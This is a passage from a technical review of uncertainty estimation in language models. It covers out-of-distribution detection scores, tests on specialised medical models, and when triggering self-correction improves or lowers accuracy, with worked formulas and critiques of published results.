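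Short questions may contain too little text for the ratio to work. With MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13 for general yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first, because its answers to OOD questions tend to be strange. Asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated a percentage of states and answered 30. Scoring the answer's probability given the question raised AUROC to 0.75. For a model fine-tuned on law, however, this score had an AUROC of 0.13 on the same questions, and scoring the answer without the question gave 0.89. An engineer would need labelled examples to choose between the two scores.

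All versions need the probability of every token under both models, which in practice means models whose parameters are public.

### Distances inside the model

The main alternative to output scores is the distance between the model's internal representation of a text and its representations of the reference texts. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) describes detectors built on sentence representations as the de facto method for text. Ren and colleagues average the network's token vectors to get one vector per text. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of 10,000 training texts and measure a new text's Mahalanobis distance from its centre.

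They then subtract the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad sample of web text. A Mahalanobis distance is another form of a Gaussian's negative log-likelihood, so the subtraction works much like Zhang and colleagues' ratio. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the subtraction raised the distance's AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 for the articles, but only from 0.944 to 0.958 for the model's summaries.

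Averaging the token vectors can hide what makes a text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts, whose vectors are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the familiar texts from the unfamiliar ones.

Their method, AP-OOD, uses several weighted averages instead:

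$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left(w_j \cdot \bar{z}_j - w_j \cdot \mu_j\right)^2$$

Each $w_j$ is a direction learned from the reference texts. The average $\bar{z}_j$ gives more weight to tokens whose vectors point in that direction, and $\mu_j$ is the same kind of average over all the reference texts. With equal weights and enough directions, $d^2$ becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The method does not change the language model.

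Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC summarisation test with four of the five OOD sources and also tested translation from English to French. These are the averages over the OOD sets:

| Score | Computed from | Summaries: AUROC | Summaries: FPR@95 | Translation: AUROC | Translation: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Output probabilities | 0.64 | 63% | 0.72 | 77% |
| Entropy | Output probabilities | 0.79 | 56% | 0.69 | 78% |
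| Mahalanobis distance | Output vectors | 0.86 | 42% | 0.71 | 84% |
| AP-OOD | Output vectors | 0.96 | 16% | 0.77 | 70% |
| AP-OOD | Input vectors | 0.99 | 5% | 0.75 | 75% |

Output scores perform far worse than the alternatives on summarization but are competitive on translation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to aleatoric uncertainty. An article has many good summaries, so the model's probabilities are spread out even when the article is familiar, whereas a sentence has fewer good translations, so a wide spread is more likely to mean that the input is unfamiliar. Still, the best detector in the translation test accepted 70% of the OOD sentences, so it would be of little use as a safeguard.

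The perplexity results for translation also vary widely between studies. Hofmann and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for texts about information technology, while Ren and colleagues had found 0.34 for the same collection. For film subtitles the figures are 0.91 and 0.36. The reason is unclear. Both teams trained their own translation models on the same data, but for very different numbers of steps (100,000 and 2 million). Engineers probably shouldn't assume that a perplexity result for one model will hold for another.

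Distance measures do not always detect unfamiliar text better than perplexity does. In the Pythia test, perplexity averaged 0.78 across five kinds of text, ahead of the Mahalanobis distance at 0.68, though AP-OOD reached 0.87. Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD without OOD examples, but at least in the summarisation and translation tests, they gave it some help by using general web text as stand-in outliers to choose a few of its settings.

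### Predicting the spread of answers in one pass

Semantic entropy usually takes about ten answers per question. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, train a small network to predict the spread of meanings before the model has written anything:

1. **Sample.** The language model answers each of 4,000 training questions 32 times.
2. **Embed.** A separate model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
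3. **Train.** The small network receives the language model's internal vector for the last token of the question. It learns to output a probability density over answer vectors, in the form of a mixture of Gaussians.
4. **Use.** For a new question, the small network predicts the density $q$ in a single pass.

The density's entropy measures how varied the answers are likely to be. Phillips and colleagues use a version called Rényi entropy, $-\log \int q(z)^2\,dz$, because it has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians. The density can also score any answer, and they treat an answer with low likelihood as out-of-domain for that question. The same list of candidate answers can therefore get different scores when the question changes.

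The method takes little compute but is not especially accurate at predicting false answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its average AUROC over several small models was 0.708. Measuring the spread of 32 sampled vectors directly gave a similar score, 0.699, but semantic entropy reached 0.804. A single-pass predictor trained on whether answers were correct reached 0.771.

The likelihood test checks whether an answer suits its question, not whether the question is familiar. It might catch a reply about French history to a question about a drug dose. It would be much less likely to catch a false answer that the model gives repeatedly, since the small network learns to predict the model's usual answers. The network's predictions could also be poor for questions unlike the 4,000 it was trained on, which is when a warning would be most useful.

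### A test on specialised medical models

MentaLLaMA and EYE-LLaMA are language models fine-tuned, respectively, to analyse mental health in social media posts and on ophthalmology. Both still answer questions outside their fields. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) found in *Polysemantic Dropout* that, on such questions, MentaLLaMA related most of its answers to mental health, while EYE-LLaMA mostly made things up.

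Their detector relies on dropout tolerance, the share of a layer's neurons that has to be switched off before the answer changes. They expect answers to familiar questions to be more robust, because training should have stored the relevant knowledge redundantly. The procedure is:

1. The model answers the question normally.
2. The system lists the 30 neurons in one layer that were most active at the last token of the answer.
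3. It switches off a few of them, has the model answer again, and asks GPT-4o whether the meaning has changed. If not, it switches off a few more.
4. The score $\alpha$ is one minus the share of neurons switched off when the answer changed, so fragile answers get high scores.
5. The system compares $\alpha$ with the scores of $n$ calibration questions from the model's own field:

$$p = \frac{(\text{number of calibration scores} \geq \alpha) + 1}{n + 1}$$

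If two of 99 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.03. The system computes $p$ for each of three layers and doubles the average. If the three values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, the result is 0.06, so the system flags the question at a threshold of 0.10 but not at 0.05. Doubling the average keeps the guarantee valid even though the layers are not independent.

Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on false alarms. If new questions from the model's field are drawn from the same source as the calibration questions, a threshold of 0.10 should flag at most 10% of them. It does not guarantee how many out-of-distribution (OOD) questions the system will catch. In the tests, false alarms stayed within the limit for EYE-LLaMA at every threshold up to 0.5. For MentaLLaMA, they exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds, which few people would want to use. Gupta and colleagues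 attribute this to unrepresentative calibration data.

The OOD questions came from COVID-QA, written by biomedical experts about research articles, and MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. (Gupta and colleagues removed the ophthalmology questions from MedMCQA when they tested EYE-LLaMA.) The AUROCs were:

| Score | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
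|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ from layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| $p$ from layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Three layers combined | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The combined results look strong, but the jump in AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77 at layer 7 is odd. A higher $\alpha$ can never give a higher $p$, so converting one to the other should barely affect AUROC. Some answers never changed, even with 30 neurons turned off, and different handling of those cases might explain part of the gap. A replication by another team would be useful.

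Gupta and colleagues compared the method only with other versions of itself, so their test doesn't show whether perplexity would have done as well. The detector could also be responding partly to the format of the questions. Multiple-choice questions made up 41% of the cases where the answer changed most easily, but 10% of those where it changed only after more than 30 neurons were turned off, and MedMCQA is entirely multiple-choice.

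The method also takes a lot of computation. If the system switches off five neurons at a time, three layers can require about 18 extra answers per question, each with a GPT-4o comparison.

### Length and direction

A detector can seem accurate just because the unfamiliar texts are longer or shorter than the familiar ones. Saghir tested for this with several scores on four tasks, including spam text messages and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The test sorts texts into bins by length, draws equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar texts from each bin, and computes AUROC on only those texts.

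One score, based on the spread and drift of the tokens' internal vectors, fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks, but a different distance score rose slightly on spam, from 0.828 to 0.848. Matching inputs by length also discards a lot of data, so the results apply only to lengths that both groups share. The analysis of that distance score kept only 30% of the spam inputs.

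If actual spam is longer than ordinary messages, length can help detect it. But counting words would take much less computation than running a language model, and it would fail as soon as spammers wrote shorter messages.

Saghir's second finding is that a distance score can rank texts backwards. The score that still worked on spam had an AUROC of 0.444 on hate speech after length matching, so it tended to rate toxic messages as more normal than ordinary ones. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same internal features reached 0.644, so the features did contain useful information.

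This happens because the two groups are spread out differently. A group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. Suppose ordinary messages are centred on the reference with a variance of 9, and toxic messages are centred one unit away with a variance of 4. The average squared distance is then 9 for ordinary messages and 5 for toxic ones, even though the toxic group's centre is farther away. When Saghir artificially gave the groups equal spread, AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on spam, so there is no simple correction.

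The reversal also appeared in separate tests on toxic online comments (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435). It isn't universal, since five of ten earlier evaluations gave results clearly above chance and the other five were inconclusive.

Saghir tested only scores computed from internal vectors, not from the output distribution, so we cannot infer from these results how perplexity or entropy would perform under the same conditions. Matching text lengths and checking the direction of the ranking are just as necessary for output scores, though. Text length caused raw likelihood's AUROC of 0.008, and perplexity ranked CNN articles backwards even though it averages over tokens. Length may also partly explain raw likelihood's good result on spam messages, because Zhang and colleagues used the same collection on which Saghir's score fell to 0.530.

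### Unfamiliar inputs and false answers

A model can give a good answer to an unfamiliar input. Ren and colleagues found that none of their scores could flag legal texts as OOD for the translation model, with AUROCs of 0.51 at most. Nearly half of the distinct words in those texts also appeared in a sample of the training data, and the model translated them better than the other unfamiliar texts. Accepting the legal texts was therefore a failure of OOD detection but probably good for the user, as with BART's correct labels for image captions. A model can also give a false answer to a familiar question, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a perfect OOD detector would accept that question too.

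Ren and colleagues also measured how well each score predicted people's ratings of the summaries, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relationship. On BBC articles, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the relative Mahalanobis distance of the summary. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar texts, it was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for the distance, and adding the two rankings together gave 0.415. The distance seems to identify sources that the model summarizes badly, while perplexity helps separate good summaries from bad ones within a familiar source.

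Some recent work treats the two problems as one. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, argue that a classifier labelling an unknown class is in effect hallucinating, and that a language model is a classifier that chooses a token at every step. They had to adapt OOD methods because the training data is usually unavailable and the vocabulary can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. One of their scores measures how far the model's internal vector is from the point where another token $c$ would become the most likely:

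$$D_c = \frac{z_{\text{top}} - z_c}{\lVert w_{\text{top}} - w_c \rVert}$$

Here $z$ is a token's logit and $w$ is the set of weights the model uses to compute it. A small distance counts as uncertainty. The system scales these distances by the size of the internal vector, then averages them over likely alternatives and over every token in the answer.

On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, this score detected a small Llama model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.692 when it used 1,000 alternative tokens and 0.682 when it used the whole vocabulary, compared with 0.632 for perplexity. The questions were not chosen to be unfamiliar, so the test supports using formulas from OOD research to find errors, but not to detect unfamiliar text. To tell whether a question falls outside its model's field, a clinic would still have to compare the question with a reference set.

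## Deciding when a language model should revise its answer

An uncertain answer can still be right, so asking a language model to reconsider every uncertain answer may do more harm than good. A trigger, or gate, is a rule for when to ask, for example when the entropy of the first answer is above a threshold.

The simplest kind of second attempt is intrinsic self-correction. The model receives the question again with its first answer and an instruction to check it, but no search results or hints about whether the answer was right. The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of second attempt, such as running a program's tests and fixing the program.

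### The four outcomes of a second pass

| First answer | Second answer | Outcome | Effect on the number of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Preserved | None |
| Right | Wrong | Harm | One fewer |
| Wrong | Right | Recovery | One more |
| Wrong | Wrong | Persistent error | None |

The recovery rate $r$ is the share of wrong first answers that become right, and the harm rate $h$ is the share of right first answers that become wrong.

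Total accuracy can hide how often revision corrects a wrong answer (a recovery) or replaces a right one with a wrong one (a harm). Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, checked the records of two models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, with no recoveries or harms, because the system nearly always kept the first answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, with 27 recoveries and 31 harms. A perfect trigger for revision could have gained Phi 27 right answers over its first answers, but no trigger could have improved OLMo's result.

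### When always revising pays

Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers. A share $1-a$ of them are wrong, and revision recovers a fraction $r$ of those. It also spoils a fraction $h$ of the share $a$ that are right. The change in accuracy is therefore

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Suppose the recovery rate is 35% and the harm rate is 5%. With an initial accuracy of 60%, revision recovers 14% of all answers and spoils 3%, a gain of 11 points. With an initial accuracy of 90%, it recovers 3.5% and spoils 4.5%, a loss of 1 point. The break-even accuracy is

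$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+h} = \frac{0.35}{0.40} = 87.5\%$$

These rates are realistic. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Zhang found that Llama-3.1-70B had a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 5.4%. Its initial accuracy was 89.3%, and revision lowered it by 1.1 points. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had the same recovery rate and a much higher harm rate of 19.1%. Revision still raised its accuracy by 25.5 points, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. With an initial accuracy of 89.3%, the same two rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 13 points.

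*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio. At accuracy $a$, the recovery rate must exceed $a/(1-a)$ times the harm rate. That multiple is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so at 95% a harm rate above about 5.3% lowers accuracy even if revision fixes every error.

### When a trigger pays

A trigger changes only the answers it flags, so the same identity applies to the flagged group alone. If a share $w$ of that group is wrong, revising it pays when $w r > (1-w) h$, or

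$$w > \frac{h}{h+r}$$

With the rates above, the cutoff is 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. Revising the flagged answers is therefore justified when more than one in eight of them is wrong, even if most are right.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 900 are right. Revising all of them corrects 35 wrong answers but makes 45 right ones wrong, a net loss of 10. If a trigger flags 200 of the answers, 60 of which are wrong, revising only those corrects 21 and makes 7 right ones wrong, a net gain of 14.

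This calculation assumes that the flagged answers have the same recovery and harm rates as the rest, which is doubtful. When a model is uncertain, it probably corrects fewer of its wrong answers because it lacks the necessary knowledge, and its right answers are probably easier to overturn. If the flagged group's recovery rate were 15% and its harm rate 20%, revising the 200 answers would correct 9 wrong ones and spoil 28 right ones. Revision would help only if more than 57% of the group's answers were wrong, well above the actual 30%. An engineer therefore has to measure both rates within the flagged group.

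Pooled rates can lead to the wrong choice, as Reitich shows with an example from GSM8K. One model wrote two answers to each problem and another model chose between them, which isn't self-correction but can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Over all the problems, the recovery rate was 11.9% and the harm rate 1.6%, so the cutoff was about 12%. In problems of six or more sentences, 46% of first answers were wrong, well above that cutoff. But within that group the recovery rate was 4.0% and the harm rate 7.5%, so the cutoff was 65%, and accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.5%. The fall amounts to three answers out of 134, and Reitich picked sentence count after comparing six features, so the result is weak evidence about long problems in general.

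The costs may also be unequal. Let $\lambda$ be the cost of spoiling a right answer, measured in recovered answers, and let $\kappa$ be the cost of a second pass in the same unit. The cutoff becomes

$$w > \frac{\lambda h + \kappa}{\lambda h + r}$$

If a spoiled answer is three times as bad as a recovered one is good ($\lambda = 3$), the cutoff rises from 12.5% to 30%. If one recovered answer is also worth 50 second passes, $\kappa$ is 0.02 and the cutoff is 34%. When only the final answer matters, $\lambda$ should normally be 1, because a spoiled answer and an uncorrected one both leave the user with one wrong answer. A higher value makes sense if someone has already started to act on the first answer, or if errors do more harm on the questions the model tends to get right. Zhang gives a general formula that includes both $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ but tested only the case in which harms and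 recoveries count equally and computation carries no penalty.

### The dispute over self-correction

The term "intrinsic self-correction" comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but some of their systems had used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right. That forces the harm rate to zero, so accuracy can't fall. The team at Google DeepMind repeated the tests with and without the key:

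| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonsenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

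The totals don't show how many errors the models fixed. Reitich points out that GPT-4's first revision on GSM8K lowered its correct answers from 191 out of 200 to 183. The model could have fixed none of its 9 wrong answers and changed 8 right ones to wrong, or fixed all 9 and changed 17 right ones to wrong. Its recovery rate could therefore have been anything from 0% to 100%.

A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. On a constrained writing task, Huang and colleagues found that revision with an earlier paper's prompts raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

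Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that earlier self-correction prompts had lowered accuracy because an instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some. They tried neutral wording and a temperature of zero, reasoning that randomness can change a model's judgment of its own answer. Averaged over their question sets, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.5% after self-correction with the old prompts but rose to 89.7% with the neutral ones. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 62.1% with the old prompts and rose to 74.8% with the neutral ones.

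All four models in the main test gained on average, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. GPT-3.5's gain on CommonsenseQA was one question out of 1,221. Neutral prompts seem to have removed most of the harm without helping the models correct many more wrong answers. Some of the benefit may also come only from reasoning that the model could have done in its first answer. When GPT-3.5 first answered without written reasoning, one form of revision raised its accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score it got when the first prompt asked for reasoning.

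The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The advice about temperature is harder to apply now that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the setting.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work showing that models could successfully correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. It found that self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning.

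### Models trained to check themselves

Many models now reason at length and re-examine a candidate answer before giving a final one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the re-examinations left the candidate answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

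Training on examples with more checking helped, mainly by making the first candidate right more often. In one comparison, it raised accuracy by 4.05 points, 3.75 of which came from better first candidates.

Some models may be able to correct themselves but rarely do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested overlook errors in their own output, and that adding the word "Wait" after an error makes a correction more likely. Models whose training included few examples of correction seldom started to correct their own errors, although they did so for errors from other sources.

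An extra pass helps less when a model has already checked its work, because its initial accuracy is higher and at least one check has already missed the remaining errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model, perhaps because stronger models make "deeper" errors. The comparison covers only three models, but it suggests that engineers shouldn't assume a correction rate measured on a weak model will hold for a strong one.

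Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested fairly recent models on a four-option mathematical reasoning task in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. Revision lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini's from 96.8% to 96.4%. Five older models revised their wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, but their accuracy barely changed.

The team then told the five models which of their answers were wrong. The models corrected between 17% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 41% (DeepSeek-R1) of them, whereas random guessing among the other three options would correct 33%. So even a trigger that flagged every wrong answer and no right ones would probably have left most of the errors uncorrected.

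More computation may help when a question contains all the information needed to answer it but takes a lot of work. Tao and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in arguing that, without outside information, revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic puzzles in which the model has to set each variable to true or false so that a formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. At most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong.

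Gains on other tasks were smaller and sometimes misleading. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5%. But Stav and colleagues' counts imply that revision made 77% of its right answers wrong and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. At those rates, revision helps only a model that starts below about 14% accuracy, so Haiku gained only because it had so few right answers to lose. Revision can still help a strong model a little if it rarely makes right answers wrong. On open-ended reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.4 points by correcting about 9% of its wrong answers while losing 0.5% of its right ones.

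### A test of 29 open models

Zhang ran the largest of these comparisons, testing 29 models with public parameters on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Some combinations of model and test were missing, leaving 82. Always revising the answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

In a separate test of 11 models on BoolQ, all five wordings of the instruction lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to switch added more harms than recoveries. These results support Liu and colleagues' finding about biased prompts, but not their claim that neutral prompts always help.

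Zhang also trained gates to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to run the second pass. A gate is a small classifier that learns from examples of recoveries and harms. It uses more than output uncertainty. Its inputs include entropy, token probabilities and the margin between "yes" and "no", but also the length of the prompt and whether the first answer was in the right format. Three cases show how much the results varied:

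| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, revision was harmful overall, but the gate let through 276 recoveries and only 106 harms. This is the best case for a trigger, because neither of the simple policies performs nearly as well.

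With Llama-3.1-8B, revising with the gate scored 26 points higher than never revising, but almost all of that gain came from the revision itself. The recorded counts suggest that the gate blocked 20 revisions that would have made right answers wrong and 12 that would have made wrong answers right, a net benefit of 8 answers out of 1,319. Even the gain from revision may partly reflect weak first answers. Qwen2.5-7B got only 21.7% of GSM8K right on its first attempt in this test, while Liu and colleagues measured 83.6% for a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. Perhaps the first prompt left too little room for reasoning, the problem Huang and colleagues had warned about.

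With Qwen3-Coder, the gate missed the entire 27.6-point gain. A trigger can fail this way when the model is confident in a wrong answer, or when the gate has learned to trigger revision too rarely.

Overall, the full gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Simple thresholds on confidence or token probabilities did so in 10 of 17, 4 of 14 and 1 of 15 runs. On BoolQ, thresholds on the format of the answer did so in 15 of 23, so it is hard to credit the gates' success there to uncertainty in particular. (The runs cover different models, so the comparison is rough.)

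Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory. For some results, the surviving records do not show that the gate was tuned on different questions from those in its final test. Many of the differences are also too small to mean much without a measure of random variation. The test includes no leading commercial models.

### Why a trigger needs two baselines

A trigger can improve accuracy over never revising even if it doesn't help identify which answers to revise. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scores 17.4% with no revision and 43.0% when it revises every answer. If a coin flip decided whether to revise each answer, expected accuracy would be about 30%, halfway between the two. That is nearly 13 points above never revising, even though the choice is random, but still well below revising everything.

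Comparing a trigger only with "always revise" can make a useless trigger look good when revision is harmful, as it is for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Flipping a coin to decide whether to revise each answer would score about 77% there, over 4 points better than always revising but worse than never revising.

The two comparisons count different answers. For $N$ questions, a trigger's gains are

$$\text{over never revising} = \frac{\text{recoveries allowed} - \text{harms allowed}}{N}$$

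$$\text{over always revising} = \frac{\text{harms blocked} - \text{recoveries blocked}}{N}$$

A trigger is more accurate than both simple policies only if both numbers are positive. The engineer can use development data to choose among the three policies, but the chosen policy may not be the best one on new data. Zhang's selected policies did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases.

A trigger that only matches "always revise" can still be worthwhile if it saves enough computation. The policies Zhang selected saved a median of 56.5% of second-pass tokens on BoolQ and 30% on GSM8K, but only 2% on Corr2Cause. These figures exclude the computation needed to produce the first answer and run the trigger.

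## What happens after uncertainty triggers a second attempt

Once a trigger flags an answer, the system can have the model reason at greater length, sample another answer, run a test, search for documents, or show the model its own uncertainty score. The choice of action seems to matter at least as much as the choice of score, since the second answer can be worse even when the trigger was right to flag the first.

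### Re-asking with more reasoning

Xinhai Sun reported one of the largest gains in *Reinforcement Inference*, submitted in February 2026. The main test gave DeepSeek-v3.2, an open model, the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with ten options each. The procedure was:

1. The model answers at a temperature of zero, and a program reads off the probability of each option letter.
2. The program flags the question if the entropy is above one threshold or the top probability is below another.
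3. The model receives each flagged question again, along with its first answer and an instruction. The instruction mentions the high entropy and tells the model to discard the answer and work from first principles.
4. The second answer replaces the first.

| Policy | Questions re-asked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never re-ask | 0% | 60.72% |
| Re-ask at random | 61.06% | about 75% |
| Re-ask when uncertain | 61.06% | 84.03% |
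| Always re-ask | 100% | 84.35% |

(The figure for random re-asking is the expected accuracy, calculated from the first and last rows.)

The model's first answers were right for 43% of the flagged questions and 89% of the others, so the trigger was good at picking out likely errors. Re-asking the flagged questions corrected 2,912 of the 4,216 wrong answers (69%) and made only 107 of the 3,131 right answers wrong (3.4%). Re-asking every question took more computation but scored 0.32 points higher than re-asking only the flagged ones.

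Gains were much smaller elsewhere. Re-asking 57.5% of the questions raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 76.4% to 77.3%, and re-asking 65.2% raised a 235-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 81.4% to 82.6%. The smaller model had initially answered 73% of the flagged questions correctly and, by subtraction, about 80% of the rest, so the trigger hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, an easier test with four answer options, accuracy rose from 91.13% to 91.18%, a gain of seven questions out of 14,042.

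### Doubts about the first pass

DeepSeek-v3.2 answered 14.4% of history questions and 16.3% of law questions correctly on its first attempt, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, scored 56.9% and 39.9% in reference results that Sun reproduces. The trigger flagged at least 98% of the questions in each subject, and re-asking raised DeepSeek's scores to 74.5% and 66.3%.

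This pattern more likely arose because the program often failed to read the answers in history and law, or because something else went wrong in the first pass, than because the model reasoned too little. Too little reasoning should hurt physics more than history, but the first-pass score in physics was 77.3%. This explanation is an inference from the scores. Sun considers 60.72% a normal result for a strong model on hard questions.

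The 60.72% score also looks low compared with other tests of DeepSeek models. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports 81.2% on MMLU-Pro for an older DeepSeek-V3 without its thinking mode, and the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives 85.0% for V3.2 with thinking. Re-asking therefore raised the model's score to about what one would have expected on the first attempt.

A restrictive setup could also produce a gap this large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 83.0% without thinking. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports only 62.5% without thinking on the 200 questions it used, and 82.5% with thinking. Perhaps the first setup let the model write out more of its working. Whatever the cause, much of Sun's gain probably comes from making up for a weak first pass.

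Sun tried to rule out an effect of the prompt alone by using the re-asking instruction in a single pass, where it did worse than the ordinary prompt. However, the instruction told the model to discard its previous answer, and in a single pass there was none. A fault in reading first-pass answers could have affected this test too.

The uncertainty figures are also odd. For right answers, the mean entropy and the mean negative log-likelihood ($-\log p$ for the correct option) are both 0.844456 nats, and their standard deviations also match to six decimals. Entropy depends on all the options, so it should exceed $-\log p$ for the top option unless all options with nonzero probability are equally likely. The program may have used only the top probability, in which case the reported number is not Shannon entropy.

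Another possibility is that the recorded distributions really were even splits, for example with all the probability on one option, half on each of two, or a third on each of three. Two further results support this. The mean Brier score for right answers, summed over all ten options, is exactly one minus the mean top probability, as it would be for even splits. Sun also tried 16 pairs of thresholds and got only three re-asking rates: 52.80%, 61.06% and 76.31%. Ordinary probabilities should give many more, but assuming even splits correctly predicts which runs share a rate in all 16 cases. For example, raising the top-probability threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 never changed the rate, because an even split cannot give a top probability between those values.

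A language model would hardly ever give several letters exactly equal probabilities, so the scores may reflect how the program processed the output more than how uncertain the model was. This too is an inference, based on published averages and not on the code. The stated thresholds don't fit the results either. Sun gives 0.8 nats and a top probability of 0.6 for the main run, which re-asked 61.06% of the questions, but every run in the comparison that used 0.6 re-asked 76.31%.

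### Reasoning only when a direct answer is uncertain

*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea more cleanly. The team had three models first answer without reasoning, then switched reasoning on when confidence was low. The questions came from seven data sets covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and logic. The team chose each confidence threshold on 10% of the data, looking for the setting that used the least computation while keeping accuracy within one point of always reasoning.

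| Model | Never reason | Always reason | Best trigger | Share of questions with reasoning | Perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 68% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 83.8% | 82.8% | 74% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 91% | 83.8% |

The "perfect trigger" turns reasoning on exactly when the direct answer is wrong. It does better than reasoning every time because reasoning sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures imply that reasoning corrected 67% of wrong direct answers and made 9% of right ones wrong.

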